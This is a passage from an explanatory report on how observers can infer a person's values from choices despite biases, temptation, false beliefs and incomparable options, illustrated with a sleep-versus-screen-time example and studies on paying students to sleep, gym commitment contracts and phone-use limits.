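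This bias is also fairly mild. Because the woman misremembers bad days at the same rate whatever she did the night before, early nights still look better to her, but they seem to raise the chance of a good day by 15 percentage points when the true figure is 20. If an evening worth 3 points is just enough to keep her up, a good day must be worth 20 points to her. An observer who used the true 20-percentage-point benefit would infer that it is worth 15.

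Confirmation bias is worse because the more confident people are, the more readily they dismiss evidence against their view. Biechy and colleagues show that someone with this bias may settle on an inferior option and never leave it. After 1,000 rounds in one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much reward as unbiased ones.

An observer can detect this bias by making an option fail every time. An unbiased person soon gives the option up, while someone with a strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and continues. The researchers prove that a limited number of forced failures is enough if the person starts out confident and dismisses bad results strongly enough. In their simulations, 16 rounds were enough to identify the right type about 95 percent of the time, assuming both types were equally common. When the program waited for users to pick the option themselves, it took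 27 rounds, but unbiased users had fewer failures on average (9.6 instead of 16.1).

The same test can also miss a fixed bias. If the woman overlooked some of her good days but never mistook a bad day for a good one, forced failures would not reveal her bias. Nobody has proved whether long observation alone could detect confirmation bias. The researchers tested only simulated users, and they say 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in real life. They would also prohibit faking results. An honest version for sleep might give her a reaction test after each short night and check whether poor scores changed her mind.

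Some mistakes disappear as people learn. A woman who just started a new shift may go to bed at the wrong time because she hasn't yet learned how much sleep the job requires. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study how to infer the goals of someone who is still learning. They prove that some methods work under certain assumptions about how the person improves, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

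### Inferring values and mistakes together

Another approach is to list the mistakes a person might make and infer the person's values and mistakes at the same time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for simulated people who walk around a small town looking for a place to eat.

Alice takes the shortest route toward a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop she passes on the way. Another branch was closer to where she started, so if she had wanted a donut all along, she would probably have gone there. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop. Her detour makes sense if she expects to give in to temptation, but not if she simply likes the café best.

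The program models many possible people, who differ in how much they like each restaurant, which restaurants they believe are open, how strongly they discount the future, whether they foresee their own lapses, and how randomly they act. It calculates how likely each person would be to take the observed route, then uses Bayes' rule to find which people are most probable. In the most probable cases, Alice either acts very randomly or failed to foresee the temptation. If she failed to foresee it, she must like the café more than donuts, but not so much more that she could resist them.

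In another example, someone eats donuts on two trips and makes a detour to the café on a third. The program gives a 59 percent probability that this person prefers the café. A version that leaves out time inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts, because they chose donuts more often.

The method avoids the absurd explanations above by considering only a few kinds of error, which don't include, for example, pursuing the opposite of what one wants. But if someone makes a mistake that isn't on the list, the program has to attribute it to something else. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that any realistic list could be complete. They cite experiments in which wrong models of human error led to large mistakes about rewards, although better models reduced them. They also describe an attempt by Rohin Shah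 and colleagues to learn people's errors from data, which ran into serious practical difficulties.

Evans and colleagues checked whether people make the same inferences as their program. They showed 120 people either Alice's route or Beth's, after two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. People rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best for Beth's. Another 71 people saw one of the routes without the earlier trips and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned preferences and false beliefs more often than temptation. For example, some thought Beth had been heading for a noodle shop and found it closed. The program also scored these three kinds of explanation highest.

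Finally, 50 people saw the two donut trips and the detour, and 54 percent of them thought the person preferred the café. This is close to the program's 59 percent, but it is also within the margin of error of an even split.

The experiments suggest that the program makes many of the same everyday assumptions about temptation and ignorance that we do. They cannot show that those assumptions are correct, because Alice and Beth are invented and have no real preferences to check against. The researchers want a better standard than human judgment.

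The examples do suggest what to look for in real life. A woman who charges her phone in the kitchen so she can't watch it in bed is doing something like Beth's detour. If she simply preferred late nights to sleep, she would have no reason to charge it there.

### What choices under uncertainty reveal

Uncertainty can also make values easier to infer. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell consider an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the diagnosis were always obvious, every doctor would treat exactly the patients who needed it, and an observer couldn't tell from their decisions how they weighed missing a heart attack against treating someone who wasn't having one. When the diagnosis is uncertain, a doctor who worries more about missing a heart attack will treat patients at a lower probability of having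 one.

The same idea works for sleep. Suppose the woman's job sometimes calls her in at 5 a.m. She would lose 10 points by staying up late before a call, and 3 points by going to bed early and missing her evening. If she always knew whether a call was coming, she would go to bed early before every call and stay up late on all other nights. She would do the same if the evening were worth 1 point or 9. If she knows only the chance of a call, she should go to bed early whenever it is at least 30 percent. An observer who sees her switch at 30 percent can infer that the evening is worth 30 percent of the loss from staying up late before a call.

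Laidlaw and Russell work out how many decisions an observer needs to see to estimate her switching point. If the chance of a call is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, 74 evenings are enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. If she rarely faces chances near 30 percent, the observer needs more evenings.

The method also allows for certain mistakes. A doctor might ignore every test except blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, and the doctor makes the best use of those two measurements, the observer can recalculate the probabilities from them and recover the trade-off as before. If the observer doesn't know what the doctor ignores, recovering the trade-off requires further technical assumptions and usually many more decisions.

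Uncertain choices can show precisely which trade-off the woman acts on, but not whether it reflects her values, because she may be biased in how she weighs consequences. With a present bias of 0.6, she would count the 10-point harm of a bad night as 6 and go to bed early only if the chance of a call was at least 50 percent. If she had no present bias but always thought a call was half as likely as it was, she would switch at a true chance of 60 percent. An observer who allowed for neither bias would conclude that she valued the evening 50 or 60 percent as much as avoiding the bad night, when she actually valued it 30 percent as much.

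### Assumptions and data that break the tie

No single kind of evidence separates every bias from every unusual weight. The table lists some that help and how each could mislead.

| What the observer adds | What it can separate | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| The same choice, made at noon | Present bias from not minding tiredness | She likes making sensible plans, or the episode turned out better than expected |
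| What she would give up next morning to feel rested | A low weight on tiredness from discounting it the night before | Being tired changes how she judges things |
| The true results of her late nights | A false memory from different circumstances | Published averages don't apply to her |
| Clear evidence that late nights harm her | Confirmation bias from accurate learning | She distrusts the test |
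| Effort to avoid temptation | Temptation from preference | She had another reason for the effort |
| The known reward of one action in each situation | Enjoying an action from wanting what it leads to | The assumed reward is wrong |
| The same choice with different consequences | Enjoying an action from wanting what it leads to | Her values also changed |
| A goal that is already known | False beliefs from unusual goals | She cares about something else too |

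The known reward works best when there is a natural zero. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read fiction in installments. The study assumed that someone who stops reading gets nothing more from the story. Going to bed has no such obvious zero, because it is worth more to a tired person than to a rested one.

Sport offers good examples of known goals. We can reasonably assume that a professional tennis player wants to win, so serves can reveal what the player believes about where to aim. Axel Anderson and colleagues, whose work Rawat and Rust describe, attribute some players' poor choices to false beliefs. A sleep researcher could similarly pay people a large sum for doing well on a morning alertness test. If the payment mattered much more to them than their evening, their bedtimes would mainly reflect their beliefs about sleep.

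Observers could also look beyond behavior to how a person decides. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, also called Alice, who bets against Bob. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that he will win. She makes the same bet either way. If we could read her decision procedure, we might see whether she estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she bet when she expected to win or to lose. To do this with a human brain, we would first have to know which parts represented cards, confidence and winning.

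Combining several kinds of data can do a lot. Suppose the woman follows the softmax formula, and an observer records how often she makes each of three choices:

| Choice | How often | Implied difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Watches the episode when she can sleep late next day | 99.3% | Episode = 5 |
| Watches the episode on an ordinary weeknight | 69% | Episode − bias × tiredness = 0.8 |
| Commits at noon to going to bed, when otherwise she would have to watch | 77% | Bias × tiredness − bias × episode = 1.2 |

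The first two lines show that tiredness counts for 4.2 points at night. The third shows that the episode counts for 3 points at noon, so her bias is 3/5, or 0.6, and the true weight of tiredness is 4.2/0.6, or 7 points. Small errors in the percentages would change the estimate only slightly. If the observer recorded 99 percent instead of 99.3, the bias would be 0.56 and the weight 6.7.

These data rule out the earlier person who doesn't mind being tired, since she would watch the episode on only 69 percent of nights before a free morning. But they do not rule out the woman's sister, who has no present bias and loses 4.2 points from a short night. If choosing bed at noon gave the sister 2 points of satisfaction in itself, she would produce the same three percentages. To tell the sisters apart, the observer could ask what each would give up the next morning to feel rested, since the woman would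 give up 7 points and her sister only 4.2.

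## Experiments on sleep and screen time

The woman in the last section was invented, so we could give her a present bias of 0.6 and then check whether an observer would find it. Nobody knows a real person's present bias in advance, so researchers have instead changed people's rewards, options or sleep and watched what they did.

### Paying students to sleep

In a study published in 2025, Avery and colleagues gave activity trackers to 508 students at Oxford and Pittsburgh. After two weeks of baseline recording, some of the students could earn money for meeting sleep targets over the next three weeks. Each Monday they chose a bedtime between 10 p.m. and 1 a.m. and an amount of sleep between seven and nine hours. In the main version at Pittsburgh, they started the week with $15. For each night from Monday to Thursday, they gained $3.75 if they met both targets and lost $3.75 if they missed either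 one.

In the parts of the experiment that had a control group, the payments raised the chance of sleeping seven to nine hours on a given night by about 6 percentage points, from a little over 40 percent. The chance of sleeping less than six hours fell by about 4 points, from roughly a quarter. Avery and colleagues put the relative changes at 13 and 16 percent, compared with 19 and 23 percent in a 2019 draft based on the first 319 students.

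Average sleep rose by only five to seven minutes. The students went to bed about 25 minutes earlier, but they also got up 9 to 12 minutes earlier. By comparison, students in the control group slept about 30 minutes longer once term ended, without being paid to. Classes and deadlines seem to have reduced students' sleep by far more than a few dollars a night could restore.

Part of the effect remained after the payments stopped, when the treated students were still about 9 percent more likely to sleep seven to nine hours. In the group with the longest follow-up, the difference lasted six weeks and disappeared around the time classes ended.

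### What a response to payment shows

A response to these payments, like a response to wages, shows that students had some control over their sleep, but not that their short nights were mistakes. In the points example at the start of the report, six hours of sleep is the woman's best choice without a payment, but a payment worth more than 2 points would make her sleep seven.

A person with present bias would respond to payment too. At 11 p.m., the woman with present bias and her unbiased sister both prefer the episode by 0.8 points. If someone paid them on the spot, either would go to bed for anything worth more than 0.8 points. But the students got their money only at the end of the experiment. With that delay, the woman would need more than 1.33 points, because she counts later rewards at 0.6 of their value, while her sister would still need more than 0.8. An experiment could try to tell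 such people apart by varying the payment date, but it would fail with anyone who can spend savings in the meantime and doesn't mind when the money arrives.

The students also kept time diaries, which showed about 40 minutes less screen time during the payment weeks and no significant change in studying, work or exercise. Someone who already spent her evenings well would also make room for sleep by cutting whatever loses the least value when she does less of it, and that could easily be a third video. The drop in screen time therefore doesn't show that the students had been wasting those 40 minutes. It also doesn't give the rate at which they traded screen time for sleep, since the trackers recorded only five to seven more minutes of sleep. About a fifth of the students provided no diaries, and the study may have been too small to detect how they used the rest of the time.

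The lasting effect is more informative. A student with fixed tastes and accurate beliefs would have gone back to her old hours when the money stopped. Students who didn't may have formed a habit, or they may have discovered that they liked being rested more than they had expected. Only the second explanation implies that they had been sleeping less because of a false belief.

### What the students believed about their sleep

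Some students were asked to predict their sleep over the next two weeks and were paid for accuracy. They predicted an average of 7.5 hours a night and slept 6.9. Students in the payment weeks also predicted how often they would meet their targets. In the first week, 70 percent were too optimistic, and in the third week, after feedback on how they had done, 70 percent still were. A few may have predicted too high on purpose, because betting on their own success gave them another reason to go to bed.

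Avery and colleagues also called students overconfident if they reported sleeping at least 30 minutes longer than their trackers showed. By this measure, 47 percent of those who averaged under seven hours were overconfident, compared with 11 percent of the rest. The researchers suggest that overconfidence may be an important cause of short sleep. However, part of this pattern arises because the same tracker data determine who is short of sleep and who is overconfident. If a tracker misses an hour of a student's sleep, or she has two unusually bad weeks, she will look both short of sleep and overconfident.

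Estimates of students' sleep depended heavily on how it was measured. Students averaged 6.85 hours on weeknights according to the trackers and 6.81 in weekly surveys, but 7.96 in time diaries. An observer who used the logarithmic formula with no minimum would give sleep a weight of 0.29 from the trackers and 0.33 from the diaries. The close match between trackers and surveys suggests that students knew roughly how much they had been sleeping on average, and that their main error was overestimating how much they would sleep in the future.

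When students who missed their targets had to name the most important reason, 47.5 percent said they had done something they preferred, 47.5 percent mentioned outside demands such as homework or caring for someone, and 5 percent said they had misjudged how long a task would take. Doing something they preferred could be a sensible trade-off or a lapse. Regret is some evidence of lapses, and 55 percent of the students who had gone to bed later than their ideal time said they regretted it most of the time. But people can also regret what they gave up, even if they would make the same choice again.

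### Choosing a harder target

People who expect to give in to temptation can use a commitment device, which restricts or penalizes their own later choices. The sleep experiment offered one by letting students choose their own targets. Every target paid the same, so a student who only wanted money should always have picked the easiest, a 1 a.m. bedtime and seven hours of sleep. About 60 percent chose a harder target at least once, and 20 percent did so every week. They missed these harder targets more than half the time, which cost them about $10 a week.

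Someone with no self-control problem seems to have little reason to risk money on a harder sleep target, because she can go to bed at eleven without one. Some students may have risked nothing, since a person who always sleeps eight hours can safely choose a target of seven and a half. But 61 percent of the harder sleep targets were longer than the student's own average before the payments began.

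The researchers also sent the weekly survey at random times between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., and students who received it before noon were 8.6 percentage points more likely to choose a bedtime earlier than 1 a.m. That looks like the woman who chooses bed at noon and the episode at night, but simple present bias doesn't predict it. Bedtime is still in the future at both 9 a.m. and 3 p.m., so students should give the same answer at both times, unless the later surveys led more of them to reply late in the evening. Temptation may instead build gradually during the day, or students may choose early bedtimes while they still feel the effects of last night. By mid-afternoon they may also know more about how much work they have left.

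Far fewer students accepted an explicit penalty. The researchers offered some of them a choice between $3.75 for each successful night and the same reward with a $3 fine for each failure, and 7 percent chose the fine.

### Contracts to go to the gym less

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested whether people who accept commitment really want to restrain themselves. They offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between an unconditional $80 and $80 only if they went at least a set number of times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer could never pay more, yet 64 percent took it when the minimum was eight visits, 49 percent when it was 12, and 32 percent when it was 16.

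Carrera and colleagues then offered the same people $80 if they went to the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27 and 34 percent accepted. Hardly any gym members need help going less, yet about half of the people who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less, according to the paper's latest abstract. Accepting a contract to go more is therefore weak evidence of a self-control problem.

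One explanation is that people judge unfamiliar offers inaccurately, which the researchers call noisy valuation. Suppose a member with no self-control problem would lose $5 on average by accepting a contract, but her estimate of its value has a random error with a standard deviation of $10. She will accept about 31 percent of the time. The same would be true of a contract to go less. These errors would cancel out if the researchers had asked members to price the contract and averaged the answers, but not in a yes-or-no choice that almost everyone should refuse. Another explanation is that some people accept because they think the researchers want them to.

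Refusing a contract is not good evidence of self-control either. A member who knows she is easily tempted may refuse because she expects to fail and lose the $80, or because her schedule is uncertain. When the researchers told some members how often they had actually gone to the gym and that members there tended to overestimate their future visits, fewer of them accepted contracts to go more often.

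Carrera and colleagues did find self-control problems by another method. A member who expects to go to the gym eight times would earn 80 cents more if her reward rose by 10 cents a visit. If she would pay a dollar for that raise, the extra 20 cents is what she would pay to make herself go more often. On average, members valued an extra visit by their future selves at between $1.78 and $3. But the members who valued extra visits most were no more likely than others to accept the contracts.

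In the researchers' model, the average member had a present bias of 0.55 but expected to behave as if it were 0.84. Such a person knows she needs help but underestimates how much. The researchers estimate that people who accepted the 12-visit contract ended up worse off by the equivalent of $18.69 on average. *When Commitment Fails* describes a similar result with savings. Low-income customers chose their own savings plans and penalties for falling behind, and 55 percent defaulted and lost money.

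These results weaken the case that students who chose harder sleep targets were biased, but don't refute it. Avery and colleagues point out that the easiest bedtime and the easiest sleep target were at opposite ends of their lists, so students who just picked the first option would not have picked both. In a later survey of students who had chosen harder targets, 92 percent of those who replied said they wanted to motivate themselves, and 2 percent said they wanted to please the researchers. But only 69 percent said they had known which targets were easier. Students who showed more present bias in a separate test about money chose early bedtimes more often, but that difference could be due to chance.

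The researchers also argue that commitment should work better for sleep than for the gym, because people get feedback on their sleep every day. Their results weaken this argument, since feedback hardly improved the students' predictions. A better test would be to copy the gym experiment by offering students a reward for staying up past 1 a.m. If many accepted, their demand for early bedtimes would be much weaker evidence of what they value.

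### How much social media use people would rather avoid

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, used both payments and commitment to study six kinds of phone app, including Facebook, YouTube and web browsers. About 2,000 American adults installed a program that recorded their screen time. For three weeks, some of them were paid $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less.

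The researchers told people about this bonus three weeks before it began. Someone who understood that using an app today makes it harder to resist tomorrow should have cut down early to make the bonus easier to earn. People predicted the lasting effects of the bonus quite accurately but barely changed their behavior beforehand. Their response was about 12 percent of what the researchers' model predicts for someone who takes full account of habits. They seem to have known about the habit without acting on it, an error that a survey of people's beliefs would miss.

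The researchers also let a randomly chosen group, which included people with and without the bonus, set daily time limits for each app that took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 percent set limits that restricted their use and kept using them until the end of the study. Across the whole group, use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks.

To estimate the total effect of weak self-control, the researchers assumed that the limits removed it completely, which they consider cautious. They then added the effect of habit. Someone who uses an app less today wants it a little less tomorrow, so in the model a direct cut of 22 minutes a day grows to 48 minutes in the long run, or 31 percent of use.

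The objection from the gym study, that people's choices may reflect noise, also applies here, and Allcott and colleagues give three replies. People kept their limits for weeks, while the gym members made a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. Pricing small changes in a reward gave an even larger estimate of how much self-control people thought they lacked. And unlike the gym contracts, the limits were most popular with people who showed other signs of a self-control problem. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect. The 31 percent estimate is less certain because it depends on how the model projects a few months of data into the long run. The surveys also included guidance on setting limits that matched people's stated ideal, which probably made the limits more effective.

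Individual participants differed widely from the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), an update written for policymakers, reports that weak self-control accounted for less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. About 42 percent had said they did not want to change how much they used their phones. An observer who lowered the estimate of everyone's interest in social media by 31 percent would therefore be wrong about most people.

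Overuse can also be common without doing much harm. The researchers estimate that weak self-control cost each person about $4.62 over three weeks. At 48 minutes of overuse a day, that is about 28 cents per excess hour, a small amount presumably because people still enjoyed most of that time. The bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better, and had no significant effect on happiness or anxiety. A 2025 experiment by Allcott and other colleagues, in which people left Facebook or Instagram for five weeks, found a gain of about 0.05 standard deviations.

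The 2026 update also describes a way to separate temptation from real need. The researchers randomly assigned people limits that they could override at once, after a wait of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all. A woman who reaches her limit at midnight and needs to answer her sister will probably wait two minutes, but if she only wants the next video, the urge may pass. The researchers are still analyzing how people responded. Most phones currently allow an immediate override.

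Some late-night screen time fits neither explanation. Bursztyn and colleagues (2025), cited in the update, found that people may stay on a platform because everyone else is there, even if they wish it did not exist. A student whose friends talk online until one may be right to stay up with them, although all of them would be happier if the conversation ended at eleven. If only she used a commitment device, she would miss the conversation. Her choice shows how she weighs sleep against being left out, but not whether she would prefer a quiet evening when nobody was online.

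### Late bedtimes and the body clock

In *Bedtime procrastination*, Kroese, De Ridder and colleagues (2014) gave that name to going to bed later than intended when nothing external keeps a person up. They surveyed 177 people about this habit, their self-control and their sleep, and regard the habit as a problem of self-regulation.

The definition excludes people kept up by a baby or a night shift, but it still covers people who change their minds about when to go to bed. A man who plans to be in bed by eleven but stays up because of an unexpectedly good conversation with his brother has gone to bed later than he intended, for a reason he may still endorse the next day.

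Some people who go to bed late could not have fallen asleep any earlier. Kühnel, Syrek and Dreher (2018), in *Why Don't You Go to Bed on Time?*, followed 108 employees with questionnaires in the evening and the next day. They argue that late bedtimes reflect chronotype, a person's biological preference for sleeping early or late, rather than weak self-control. Kroese, Adriaanse and colleagues (2018) replied in a commentary with the same title that a conflict between a person's body clock and society's schedule does not rule out a self-regulation problem. They add that treating late bedtimes as a self-regulation problem helps researchers develop ways to change them.

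Both sides could be right about different people. Suppose two women intend to be in bed by eleven but stay up until one. The first would fall asleep at eleven if she put her phone away. The second would not fall asleep before one whatever she did, so her choice at eleven is between watching a video and lying in bed awake for two hours. An observer who assumed she could get seven hours of sleep on a work night would wrongly infer that she cares little about sleep or has a present bias.

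The tracker data give some idea of how common the second case is among students. When the payments led students to go to bed earlier, the share of time in bed that they spent asleep did not fall significantly, so on average they were not just lying awake to earn the money. But students could choose a target as late as 1 a.m., so the result is weak evidence about people whose body clocks are very late.

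Suh (2026), in *Why we postpone sleep*, raises the further possibility that people delay going to bed because they are still too alert to sleep and are waiting to calm down. In that case, they watch the late video partly to help them fall asleep, and the time they spend on it overstates how much they enjoy it.

### When feeling sleepy is a poor guide

People can trade sleep for other things sensibly only if they have some idea of how losing it affects them. In *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness*, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) tested this by randomly assigning people to four, six or eight hours in bed every night for two weeks. Another group went without sleep for three days. The study had 48 volunteers aged 21 to 38, according to Science News' *Sleep debt exacts deceptive cost*.

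Sleeping six hours or less a night eventually reduced people's mental performance as much as going up to two nights without sleep. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose at first and then leveled off, while their performance kept getting worse. The four-hour group performed worse than the six-hour group but did not report becoming sleepy any faster. Someone who chose her bedtime by how tired she felt would therefore see little reason to prefer six hours to four.

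Other experiments have mostly found the same pattern. *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* describes several in which the first short night made people clearly sleepier and later ones added only a little, although in one experiment sleepiness built up strongly from the second night. The amount of sleep matters for performance. In *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction*, lapses of attention increased at the same rate in the first week whether people had 5 or 6.5 hours in bed. In the second week, lapses increased much faster with 5 hours but at about the same rate as before with 6.5 hours.

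Weekend sleep may not reveal the shortage either. *Changes in sleep architecture during recurrent cycles of sleep restriction* found that young adults' sleep stages returned to their normal pattern after one or two nights with eight hours in bed. In Van Dongen's study, changes in people's sleep did not match the decline in their performance.

This is good evidence that people can badly misjudge the effects of short nights, but the researchers chose how long the participants slept. People who sleep six hours at home may be more likely to need less sleep, since anyone who suffered badly from it would have had a reason to stop. They may also learn from their mistakes at work about effects they can't feel. The reaction tests suggested earlier would be better evidence about our woman, because she would take them after her own short nights.

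Avery and colleagues describe an experiment in Chennai, India, in which Bessone and colleagues (2021) randomly gave poor city residents incentives to sleep longer at night. The extra sleep had little short-run effect on their work and earnings, but naps improved their attention and well-being. The sunset studies, by contrast, found that more sleep led to large gains in pay. Avery and colleagues suggest that sleeping conditions may explain why results differ between places, since noise or a bad mattress can make sleep worse.

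Workers who give up an extra half-hour of sleep in a hot, noisy room are not making a mistake if it would do nothing for them, even if laboratory studies show that people in quiet bedrooms would benefit. The benefit of naps also doesn't show that workers were wrong not to take them, because many had probably had nowhere to lie down. But the experiment measured effects over a short period, so it cannot rule out slower harm to health. It also doesn't show whether people simply enjoy a longer night.

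### What each design can distinguish

| Design | What it can separate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pay people to sleep more or use their phones less | Behavior they can change from behavior they can't | Whether the earlier choice was a mistake |
| Keep watching after the payments stop | A temporary response to money from a lasting change | Whether people formed a habit or learned something |
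| Compare predictions with tracker data | Accurate expectations from hopeful ones | Whether accurate expectations would change their choices |
| Ask for targets at random times of day | Stable plans from plans that shift | Whether temptation, tiredness or new information shifted them |
| Offer a commitment device | Little by itself | Noise and social pressure among those who accept, and fear of failing among those who refuse |
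| Offer contracts to do more and to do less | A wish for self-control from a tendency to accept anything | How strong any one person's bias is |
| Ask what a slightly higher reward is worth | Wanting to change one's own behavior from wanting the money | Problems that people don't know they have |
| Make people wait before overriding a limit | A passing urge from a lasting need | Whether they gave up only because waiting was annoying |
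| Record intended bedtimes, actual bedtimes and chronotype | Late nights that fit a person's body clock from those that don't | Whether the person changed her mind or gave in |
| Assign short nights and test performance | How tired people feel from how well they function | Whether people who choose short nights are affected in the same way |
| Help people sleep longer at home | Extra sleep that improves work from extra sleep that doesn't | Enjoyment and long-term health |

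## Values that may have no common scale

The experiments on sleep and screen time were designed to separate what people value from temptation, false beliefs and noise, on the assumption that each person has settled weights. But when the woman hesitates between an evening with a friend and a full night's sleep, she may have no exact rate at which she would trade one for the other. If so, even perfect data would not reveal such a rate.

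### Several values without a common unit

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, such as friendship and health, rather than a single one, such as pleasure, that explains why everything else is good. Values are incommensurable if they have no common unit of measurement. Options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Some philosophers use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) distinguishes them, since things with no common unit can still be comparable. For example, the ancient Greeks, who did not recognize irrational numbers, had no common unit for a square's side and diagonal, but they could see that the diagonal was longer.

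Someone can accept both pluralism and incommensurability and still rank everything. Suppose a woman would never give up any of her friend's trust for any amount of sleep. She can rank all her options by trust first and sleep second, even though no number of hours of sleep equals a unit of trust. The philosopher James Griffin calls this kind of priority trumping.

If two options are incomparable, they are also incommensurable, because a common scale would put them in order. Most philosophers who believe in incomparable options are pluralists about value, but incomparability may not require pluralism. Ruth Chang, drawing on John Stuart Mill, points out that even a single value such as pleasure could vary in quality as well as quantity, which might make some pleasures impossible to rank.

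### When a slightly better evening settles nothing

Suppose the woman can either have dinner with an old friend who is in town for one night or sleep eight hours before work. After careful thought, she judges that neither is better. It seems to follow that they are equally good. Then her friend suggests a restaurant with slightly better food, and she still can't say that dinner is better than sleep. If the two had been exactly equal, any improvement would have settled the matter, as a gram tips a balanced pair of scales. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument:

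1. Neither the plain dinner nor the sleep is better than the other.
2. The improved dinner is better than the plain one.
3. The improved dinner is not better than the sleep.
4. Therefore, the plain dinner and the sleep were not equally good.

The argument depends on her judgments in steps 1 and 3, and she could be wrong about either. Donald Regan holds that, of any two things, either one is better or they are exactly equal. On that view, she hesitates because she doesn't know which of these is true.

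It would be hard to settle this by watching her choose. Suppose dinner and sleep are equal in value, better food adds 0.1 points to dinner, and she follows the softmax formula. She would choose dinner on 52.5 percent of such nights instead of 50, and an observer would need well over a thousand nights to notice the difference. It would be more revealing if she also always picked the better restaurant over the plain one, since softmax predicts she would do so only 52.5 percent of the time. Even then, her errors might affect both dinners alike, and so cancel out when she compares two restaurants but not when she compares a restaurant with sleep.

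### Incomparable, on a par or vague

Joseph Raz accepts that some options are incomparable. In his example, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinetist, and neither career is better than the other, but they aren't equally good either. One objection is that nothing could then justify choosing either. One possible reply uses the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between optimizing and maximizing. Optimizing means choosing an option at least as good as every other, which is impossible here. Maximizing means choosing an option that no other option beats, and both careers meet that standard.

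Raz also thinks that some relationships depend on refusing to make certain comparisons. Many people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. According to Raz, people who see companionship and money as comparable are not capable of companionship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas that fit this idea. People tended to choose things like friendship over money, and they found those choices the easiest. The researchers concluded that people were following a rule rather than calculating a trade-off. If so, an observer might infer a very high price for friendship from such choices, even though price played no part in them.

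Chang thinks that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equally good, because they can be "on a par". To adapt her argument, imagine a series of dinners, each slightly worse than the last, ending with one at which the friend stares at a phone all night. That dinner is clearly worse than a full night's sleep, so the two are comparable. Chang holds that a small change in one respect can't make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. Applied to each step back up the series, this principle implies that the original dinner is comparable with sleep too. Since that dinner is not better than sleep, worse or equally good, the two must be on a par.

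Critics question this step-by-step reasoning. A similar argument seems to prove that a single grain of sand is a heap, because removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

John Broome thinks "better" is vague, as "bald" is. If we line up possible dinners from worst to best, sleep is better than the worst and worse than the best. It is neither true nor false that the dinners in the middle are better than sleep. Broome's argument relies on the principle that if it is false that sleep is better than a dinner, and not false that the dinner is better than sleep, then the dinner is better. This rules out a middle zone in which only the edges are vague, because a dinner at the upper edge would count as better than sleep. Other philosophers have given many counterexamples to the principle. Some defenders of the vagueness view do without it and argue that since evaluative words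 are vague anyway, we don't need a more mysterious explanation.

Whichever view is right, an observer faces a similar limit. Suppose we rate dinners from 0 to 10, and the woman clearly prefers sleep when the dinner rates below about 4 and clearly prefers the dinner when it rates above about 7. More questions could locate those two bounds more precisely, but they would not shrink the range between them to a point. The earlier range of 0.29 to 0.57 for her weight on health, by contrast, was wide only because we had seen too few choices.

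### Telling indecision from indifference

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that behavior alone cannot distinguish three explanations for someone choosing Lisbon over Barcelona. The person may prefer Lisbon, may be unable to compare the cities and pick one arbitrarily, or may find the choice hard at first and come to prefer Lisbon after more thought. The argument clearly holds for a single choice, but a well-chosen set of choices can reveal more.

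Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, proposed a way to tell the two apart. If a person is indifferent between two options, she should treat them in the same way when she compares them with anything else. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, apply the idea to people whose choices vary from one occasion to the next. One of their examples, with our woman's options filled in, looks like this:

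| Options on offer | Chooses sleep | Chooses improved dinner | Chooses plain dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep or improved dinner | 50% | 50% | – |
| Sleep or plain dinner | 50% | – | 50% |
| Improved or plain dinner | – | 100% | 0% |

If she were indifferent between sleep and each dinner, she would have to be indifferent between the dinners too, but she always takes the improved one. Her choices in the table therefore can't come from indifference, though they could come from indecision.

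Changing moods can also explain it. If she is tired on half the evenings, she might prefer sleep to either dinner on those nights and either dinner to sleep on the rest. Her choices would then show the same percentages, though she is never undecided. Ok and Tserenjigmid prove more generally that choices generated by a standard model of fluctuating tastes can always be mistaken for indecision in this test.

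The test is also fragile, because it depends only on whether she ever chooses an option, not how often. If she picked the plain dinner by mistake one time in a hundred, she would count as indifferent between all three. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore treat it as a first check that can rule out an explanation but can't confirm one.

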